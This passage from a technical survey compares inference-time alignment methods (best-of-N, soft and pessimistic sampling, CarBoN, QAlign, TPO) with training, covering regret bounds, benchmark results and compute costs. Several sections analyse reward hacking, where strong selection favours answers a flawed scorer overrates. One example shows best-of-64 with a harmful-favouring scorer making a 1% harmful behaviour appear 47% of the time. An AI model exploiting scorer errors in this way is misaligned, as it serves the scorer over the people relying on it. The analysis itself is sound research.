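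One of their experiments used 60,000 responses to a single prompt from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They set the proxy equal to the true reward except for the highest-scoring responses, where they made the true reward fall as the proxy rose. Even when this affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a tuned $\beta$ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N when N was about 50 or more.

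In another experiment, the proxies' errors arose during training. Small proxies were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with 25% label noise, and used to score 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. With several proxies, the true reward rose and then fell as steering got stronger, and tuning the strength kept it at its peak. When a proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best setting was to ignore the proxy. The "true" reward in both experiments came from a reward model, so neither shows how people would judge the answers.

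Ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N can do slightly better than a tuned soft best-of-N. In the worked example, best-of-8 reaches a quality of 0.75, while soft best-of-N with a very large number of samples reaches at most 0.74, at $\beta$ of about 0.11. The advantage of soft best-of-N is that its quality stays near 0.74 as the number of samples grows, while the quality of ordinary best-of-N falls to 0.50.

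### Coverage, regret and pessimism

How much harm a scorer's errors can do depends on how often the base model gives good answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work this out using regret, the true reward of a good comparison distribution $q$ minus that of the method. The bound uses the same coverage coefficient as the one for soft best-of-N, $C = \sum_y q(y)^2/p(y)$. If $q$ is the base model's distribution restricted to correct answers, $C$ is one divided by the base model's chance of being correct. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square difference between the proxy and the true reward over the base model's answers. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the regret of best-of-N is at most about

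$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

The term $C/N$ shrinks as $N$ grows because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The term $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$ grows because best-of-N can make an answer up to $N$ times as likely as it is in ordinary sampling, which magnifies any error in its score. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong but gets the highest possible score, best-of-8 returns such an answer 0.8% of the time, best-of-64 6% and best-of-1,000 63%. A scorer that rarely errs on ordinary samples can therefore be unreliable when $N$ is large.

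Huang and colleagues prove that this growth actually occurs on some problems, and that even the best choice of N can leave regret proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. No method can guarantee regret below about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, but some methods achieve that rate. Halving the scorer's error halves $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$ but reduces $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ by only 37%.

Their own method, InferenceTimePessimism, achieves the better rate by aiming for a different distribution:

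$$q(y) = p(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the solution when the penalty for leaving the base model is the $\chi^2$-divergence instead of the KL divergence. An answer's probability now grows in a straight line with its reward, and no answer can become more than $1 + 1/\beta$ times as likely. At $\beta = 0.1$ the limit is 11, while the exponential tilt can make an answer up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely. The method is pessimistic in the sense that it limits how much a high score can do for a rare answer.

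To sample from this distribution, the program draws N answers and uses their scores to estimate $\lambda$. It then goes through the answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to the factor that multiplies $p(y)$, and stops at the first one it accepts. Drawing more samples improves the approximation without strengthening the selection. In the worked example, with $\beta = 0.05$ and many samples, the method discards everything below the 68th percentile, makes the top answers 6.3 times as likely, and reaches an average quality of 0.77, which is higher than best-of-N or soft best-of-N can reach there.

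Huang and colleagues compared the two methods using Phi-3-Mini and up to 8,192 samples per question. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model.

| Scorer (parameters) | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +0.9% | +3.3% | +3.4% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% | +15.4% | +18.4% |
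| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% | +41.7% | +41.5% |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

With the weakest scorer, best-of-N improved accuracy on the grade-school problems in GSM8K at smaller N, but at N = 8,192 it made the model less accurate than it was with no selection. Most of the other differences are within the margin of error, which is about four points on MATH. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because it uses the best $\beta$ for that method but fixes N at 8,192 for best-of-N.

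Huang and colleagues suspect that the methods score alike because the true reward in these tests depends only on whether an answer is right or wrong. The ideal distribution then raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, and in that case best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to optimal. This fits the finding in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-N is nearly optimal for win rate.

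### Softer selection and mixed weights

Aminian and colleagues derive a regret bound for soft best-of-N, using percentiles as rewards. Let $\hat C$ be one divided by the base model's probability of giving an answer with the highest proxy reward, and $C^*$ the same for the highest true reward. The regret is at most

$$e_\beta\left(\sqrt{\hat C}+\sqrt{C^*}\right) + \sqrt{2\log\left(1+\frac{\hat C-1}{N}\right)} + \beta\log C^*$$

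The error $e_\beta$ lies between the root-mean-square error and the largest error on any answer, and it grows as $\beta$ shrinks. A smaller $\beta$ reduces the loss from caution, $\beta \log C^*$, but makes the method more sensitive to the scorer's largest errors. For ordinary best-of-N, where $\beta$ approaches zero, $e_\beta$ is the largest error.

Unlike the bound from Huang and colleagues, this one doesn't grow with N, but it is often too loose to be useful. If the best answers have a probability of 1% under both rewards, $\sqrt{\hat C}+\sqrt{C^*}$ is 20. The bound for best-of-N then guarantees something only if the scorer is within 0.05 of the true reward on every possible answer.

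Aminian and colleagues also tested soft best-of-N on prompts meant to provoke harmful responses, using a one-billion-parameter Olmo model and another language model as the judge. With a good reward model, harmlessness scores ranged from roughly 0.50 to 0.85 as N rose to 256. With a poor one, ordinary best-of-N got worse at large N, and softer selection reduced the decline. But both effects were small, since all the scores with the poor model were between roughly 0.48 and 0.52. The poor reward model had 7 billion parameters and the good one 8 billion, so size doesn't explain the difference.

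A developer can also use the base model's probabilities to counterbalance the scorer. In *Temper and Tilt*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino do this with separate weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. On their science questions, the base model was right 63.4% of the time with ordinary sampling and 66.1% when it always took its most likely answer. Following the scorer alone gave exactly the scorer's accuracy, which could be far lower. Combining the two with fitted weights generally did better than using either alone. When they fixed $\alpha$ at 1 and did not allow $\gamma$ to be negative, a setup they consider essentially equivalent to HedgeTune, accuracy fell back to the base model's level if the scorer was poor.

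A further experiment combined four language models on GSM8K, using each model's average log-probability per token as a score. The weights were again fitted on 200 questions with known answers. When Gemma-3-1B wrote the answers, Phi-3.5-mini, the most accurate of the four, received a weight of 33.9, and the next highest weight was 10.2. Phi-3.5-mini solves 81.5% of the problems by itself and Gemma 43.7%, so much of the gain probably came from using a stronger model to judge the answers. When Phi-3.5-mini wrote the answers, every method helped only slightly.

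Capping the reward is simpler. If rewards lie between 0 and $B$, the tilted distribution can't make any answer more than $e^{B/\beta}$ times as likely, so its KL divergence from the base model is at most $B/\beta$. Wang and colleagues use such a cap in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* because they found that overcoming a base model's bias takes stronger rewards, which also increase the risk of reward hacking. The cap limits how far the distribution can move from the base model but doesn't ensure that the answers improve. The right cap, like the right $\beta$ for the pessimistic method, depends on the scorer's accuracy, which nobody can measure without some trusted judgments.

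### One scorer for fitting and selection

CarBoN's scorer chooses both the rollouts for the fit and the final answer, so its errors can compound.

In an invented example with 64 rollouts and weighted selection, the right answer makes up 30% of the base model's rollouts and scores 0.90, while one wrong answer makes up 25% and scores 0.95. The other rollouts score lower and reach many different answers. About eight of the 32 rollouts in the first batch then give that wrong answer, and they fill all eight places in the fit. Suppose the fit moves the second batch one tenth of the way towards the selected rollouts.

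| | Right answer | Overrated wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the first batch | 30% | 25% |
| Share of the selected rollouts | 0% | 100% |
| Share of the second batch | 27% | 32.5% |
| Total score without calibration | 17.3 | 15.2 |
| Total score with calibration | 16.4 | 17.5 |

Without calibration, weighted selection returns the right answer, because agreement among the rollouts outweighs the scorer's mistake. With calibration, agreement no longer outweighs it, even though the fit is weak. The highest-score rule would return the wrong answer with or without calibration.

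A stronger fit would increase the risk. By the earlier calculation, if the fit matched its target exactly, CarBoN's 64 rollouts would contain as many of the very highest-scoring answers as 160 ordinary rollouts. On the quality curve given at the start, this would lower average quality under the highest-score rule from 0.60 to about 0.55. With a budget well below the hacking threshold, the same extra selection would improve quality.

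In practice, the fit moves much less than this, because it adjusts only one vector and a temperature in 100 small steps. But these restrictions limit only how far it moves. If the scorer overrates solutions for their layout or stock phrases, the fit can still pass that error on to the second batch, because a constant shift easily reproduces such features.

This reasoning rests on the method's design, and existing tests bear on it only indirectly. When Tang and colleagues partly corrupted the scorer's ranking, the selected rollouts were still correct more often than the full batch, but this advantage disappeared as the ranking became random. Random corruption acts like independent noise, which weakens selection without favouring any particular mistake. A better test would use one scorer for the fit and another, with different weaknesses, for the final choice. A developer could also add a known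 bias, such as a bonus for confident wording, and measure how much calibration magnifies it.

The scorer's errors already appear to limit selection on MATH-500. When the highest-scoring answer was chosen, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did no better with ordinary best-of-256 than with best-of-8, although the larger batches must contain a correct answer more often. CarBoN still improved on best-of-256, so using the scorer twice did no visible harm there.

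### When good answers are almost absent

Even a perfect scorer can't select a good answer that the model never samples. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* calculates that a 95% chance of drawing at least one good answer takes about 30,000 samples if good answers have a total probability of one in 10,000, and about 3 million if that probability is one in a million.

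Changing the probabilities may not avoid this problem if the scorer also rewards wrong answers, even though a small enough $\beta$ can make any possible answer likely. Suppose good answers have a reward of 1 and a total probability of one in a million, and all others have a reward of 0. The tilted distribution gives the good answers a probability of 2% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 50% at $\beta = 0.072$. If the scorer also gives a reward of 1 to some wrong answers, with a total probability of one in 10,000, the tilt multiplies the probabilities of both groups by the same factor. The wrong answers therefore remain 100 times as common as the good ones at any $\beta$.

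Errors of this kind are hard to detect in advance. A scorer could be completely wrong about every answer in a group with a total probability of one in 10,000 and still have a root-mean-square error of only 0.01. Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound of $\frac{1}{4}\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$ on the loss for any method, which is 0.25 when $C = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. This means that for any method, some combination of true reward and scorer, with an error of at most 0.01, makes the method lose at least a quarter of the full reward range, though the combination can differ between methods.

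Steering can produce even low-probability answers if the scorer is reliable on unfinished text. In the earlier example of texts without the letter c, checking each letter made every text valid because the checker supplied the missing information one step at a time. Few reasoning problems have such a checker. If a question depends on a fact that neither the language model nor the scorer has learned, steering can only make one of the model's guesses more frequent.

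## What is gained and lost by leaving the weights unchanged?

Training and steering can aim for the same tilted distribution. Training takes a large amount of computation once, while steering takes extra on every question, so training uses less computation in total once the model has answered enough questions.

### The break-even point

If training takes $C$ operations and steering adds $c$ operations per question, steering will have used as many operations as training after $C/c$ questions. Faria and Smith (2025) give a suitable value for $C$ in *Sample, Don't Search*. They estimate that it took about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ operations to train Tülu3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 271,000 pairs of responses.

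The table combines this figure with the assumptions that answers have 500 tokens, the reward model also has 8 billion parameters, and each model uses two operations per parameter for every token it processes. QAlign, Faria and Smith's own method, repeatedly revises one answer.

| Steering method | Extra operations per question | Questions to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 146,000 |
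| Best-of-64 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 17,000 |
| QAlign, 1,024 revisions | 8.2 × 10¹⁵ | 2,100 |

A service with a million requests a day would pass all three figures within four hours. Steering makes more sense for a research group with a few hundred questions, or for a reward that will soon change.

These figures apply only if the reward model already exists. Training one on the same pairs takes about six operations per parameter per token, compared with eight for DPO, which also runs a frozen copy of the original model. A developer who has to train the reward model first saves only a quarter of the training compute, and the extra sampling in best-of-64 uses up that saving after about 4,300 questions.

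Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, estimate the compute needed to train and to steer a model with 70 billion parameters. DPO on 64,000 examples took about 7.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, and their steering method takes 9.3 × 10¹⁵ per question. They describe the second figure as less than 0.01% of the first, but it is 0.013%. At that rate, steering uses more total compute than training after about 7,800 questions.

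For hosted models, prices are a more direct measure of cost. *FineVerify* (2026) reports that answering a web-search question with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini cost $0.11 on average with one attempt and $0.41 with best-of-4, a difference of $300,000 over a million questions. Checking each answer many times can cost far more. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) estimates that drawing 200 answers to one question and checking each 50 times takes about 130 million output tokens. At GPT-5-mini's price of $2 per million, those tokens would cost $260.

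A program can reduce the compute used per question by learning when extra samples are worthwhile, but this too requires compute up front. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) reports that fitting such a program took about 30 million tokens. The program saved 2,150 tokens per question compared with the best fixed number of samples, so it takes about 14,000 questions to save as many tokens as the fitting used.

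### Tests against trained models

QAlign revises the answer from a random position each time, as Karan and Du's power sampler does, but it uses an external reward. The probability of replacing the current answer $y$ with the revised answer $y'$ is

$$\min\!\left(1,\; e^{(r(y')-r(y))/\beta}\,\frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in $y$. The base model's probabilities cancel because the model itself proposes the new text, and the length ratio corrects for the random choice of position. In the long run, the answers follow the tilted distribution. The program then returns the most common final answer or, for open-ended requests, the response most similar to the others.

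Faria and Smith applied QAlign to the pre-DPO version of Tülu3-8B and compared the results with majority voting on the DPO model's answers. Each method used 1,024 samples, and the scorer was trained on the same preference data as the DPO model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, MMLU-Redux general and academic knowledge, and IFEval the ability to follow detailed instructions.

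| Test | Frozen model, best-of-N | Frozen model, majority vote | Frozen model, QAlign | DPO model, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

QAlign had the higher average, but the DPO model was slightly ahead on three of the five tests. Without TruthfulQA, the averages were 70.9% and 70.7%. Best-of-N did much worse than either, probably because picking the highest of 1,024 scores tends to select answers that the reward model overrates. The choice of steering method therefore mattered more here than the choice between steering and training.

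Li and colleagues' test-time preference optimisation (TPO) steers the language model with written criticism instead of changing its logits. The reward model picks out the best and worst of five responses. The language model then explains why one is better, suggests improvements and writes five new responses. In the main tests, it did this twice. Li and colleagues used the same reward model to choose the training pairs for DPO, so the main difference between TPO and DPO in their comparison is whether the reward model is used during sampling or training.

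On MATH-500, their 70-billion-parameter model scored 61.8% with neither method, 63.4% after DPO and 71.2% with TPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, TPO's win rate against a reference model was 40.5% and DPO's was 23.1%. When corrected for response length, the rates were 33.0% and 32.3%, so most of TPO's advantage there probably came from writing longer responses. TPO also generated 15 responses per question, plus the criticism, while the DPO model gave only one response. With an 8-billion-parameter model, TPO lowered the reward from round to round, which Li and colleagues attribute to the smaller model's weaker ability to follow instructions.

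Token-level guidance can also rival training, depending on the base model. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* applies a learned value function only where the model is uncertain. With 20–40% of tokens steered, Qwen3 base models matched or beat Qwen's instruction-tuned versions on most tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. Steered Llama-3 base models matched their instruction-tuned versions on harmlessness but not on helpfulness or honesty, partly because they wrote less fluently. The reward models that supplied the training signal and graded the responses both belong to the Skywork family, which may favour steering.

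Training has a clearer advantage on hard mathematics, at least over samplers that use only the model's own probabilities. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) compared reinforcement learning on known answers with power sampling and beam search, which here looks for the most likely text. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 65.8% with power sampling, 69.2% with beam search and 66.9% after training. On the harder problems of the AIME and HMMT competitions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored lower with either sampler than with ordinary sampling, while training raised its score. Training the smaller model took 128,000 rollouts, as many as best-of-64 generates for 2,000 questions, plus the computation to update the weights.

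Developers can also combine the two approaches. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, run a DPO model alongside the version from before DPO. They discard tokens that the DPO model considers much less likely than its first choice. From the rest, they pick the one whose probability DPO raised by the largest factor:

$$\arg\max_v\;\log\frac{p_{\text{DPO}}(v \mid y_{<t}, x)}{p_{\text{before}}(v \mid y_{<t}, x)}$$

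This removes much of the original model's influence, which DPO preserves. On six datasets and four models, the responses beat the DPO model's ordinary responses in 60–99% of comparisons. They beat best-of-2, which takes a similar amount of computation, in 59–95%. These win rates are based on reward scores, so they may overstate the improvement people would notice. *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) instead trains models for the sampling procedure that will later be used with them.

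### Changing the reward between requests

Wang and colleagues point out that training commits a model to one set of preferences that is hard to change afterwards. With steering, a program can use a different reward for each user or request. In LARA, for example, one number sets the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

Suppose 100 customers want different balances and each asks 1,000 questions. Training a separate 8-billion-parameter model for each customer, using the compute given above, would take about 17 times as many operations as running best-of-64 on all 100,000 questions. But most of this saving in compute disappears if existing scorers can't represent what the customers want and each customer needs a new reward model.

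Steering is also easy to undo, since switching it off restores the original model exactly, while training that overwrites the weights can't be reversed without a saved copy. Training a small set of added weights has the same advantage as steering, because a developer can remove them later. *DiffPO* (2025) falls between steering and retraining, since it trains one separate module that improves the responses of several base models. It reports better results than DPO.

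A model with unchanged weights also keeps its faults. If a developer releases the weights of a model that is safe only with steering, anyone can run it without the steering.

CarBoN discards its correction after each question and starts again on the next, even if the two are similar. This prevents a bad correction from affecting later questions, but it also means that good corrections can't be reused. Berdoz and colleagues keep some of the benefit of steering by using steered responses as data for another round of DPO, after which the model performs better even with ordinary sampling.

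*Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* (2026) describes an intervention that helped much more during training than with fixed weights. The intervention adds vectors to a model's activations and does not use a reward to guide sampling. With Qwen3-1.7B's weights fixed, it changed average accuracy on mathematics tests only from 18.74% to 18.86%. Using the vectors to vary the rollouts during reinforcement learning raised the trained model's accuracy from 25.47% to 30.34%.

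### Access, memory and delay

The methods differ in how much access to the language model they need.

| Method | What the program needs |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Finished answers |
| QAlign | Finished answers, and a way to make the model continue a partial answer |
| Token-level guidance | Probabilities of the candidate tokens at every position, and control over which one comes next |
| CarBoN | Logits and the output matrix for the fit, and a way to change the logits afterwards |
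| Reward gradients, as in ∇-Reasoner | Logits, the reward model's weights, and a vocabulary that both models share |

Hosted services often return only text, which rules out the methods in the last three rows. Faria and Smith argue that QAlign would work with closed models, but they tested only open ones. CarBoN's shift is the same at every position, so a service could in principle support it by letting customers add a fixed amount to each vocabulary token's logit. Customers would still need the logits and output matrix to calculate those amounts.

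Blending the predictions of two language models requires probabilities from both and a way to match their tokens. Even if the models make similar predictions, one may not guide the other well. Gan and colleagues measured how often the guiding model's suggested token was among the base model's 50 most likely tokens. This rate did not correlate significantly with performance on any of six benchmarks.

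The scorer also takes up memory. At two bytes per parameter, CarBoN's scorer needs about 14 gigabytes, compared with about 2 for the smallest model it steers. The value model in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* is normally as large as the language model, which doubles the memory needed for weights. However, a 4-billion-parameter value model could also guide a 14-billion-parameter language model.

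More hardware cannot remove all of the delay, because CarBoN must run its two batches in sequence and QAlign must do the same with its 1,024 revisions. However, QAlign generates only about half as many tokens as the same number of independent samples, because each revision keeps half the answer on average.

### Testing the system that answers

A steered system consists of the language model, the sampling procedure and the scorer, so testing the language model alone can give a misleading picture of how the system behaves.

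Lin and Zhang tested the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct weights with and without several steering methods. Best-of-64 raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 84.0% to 92.8%, and on MMLU-Pro from 44.1% to 52.5%. SEA, which revises the logits by following the reward's gradient, reduced the success rate of attacks from 54.0% to 42.2% but lowered the helpfulness score from 8.03 to 7.34. An evaluator who tested only the unsteered model would have missed both the higher accuracy with best-of-64 and the lower helpfulness with SEA.

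Steering can also make rare behaviour common. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of request harmfully 1% of the time. Someone who runs best-of-64 with a scorer that ranks harmful answers highest will get a harmful answer 47% of the time. The weights are the same in both cases, so comparing the deployed model's weights with the tested model's would not reveal the difference.

Anyone evaluating a steered system should record at least the scorer's version, the steering strength, the number of rollouts and the rule for choosing the final answer, because each can change the results substantially. In Gan and colleagues' tests, the same base model could improve or get worse depending only on which model guided it. The threshold in Einbinder and colleagues' filter affects safe responses as well as risky ones.

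If users can choose their own reward, one test can't cover every version of the system. An evaluator would have to test the default and the extremes of the permitted settings, and repeat the tests when the developer replaces the scorer, even if the language model stays the same.
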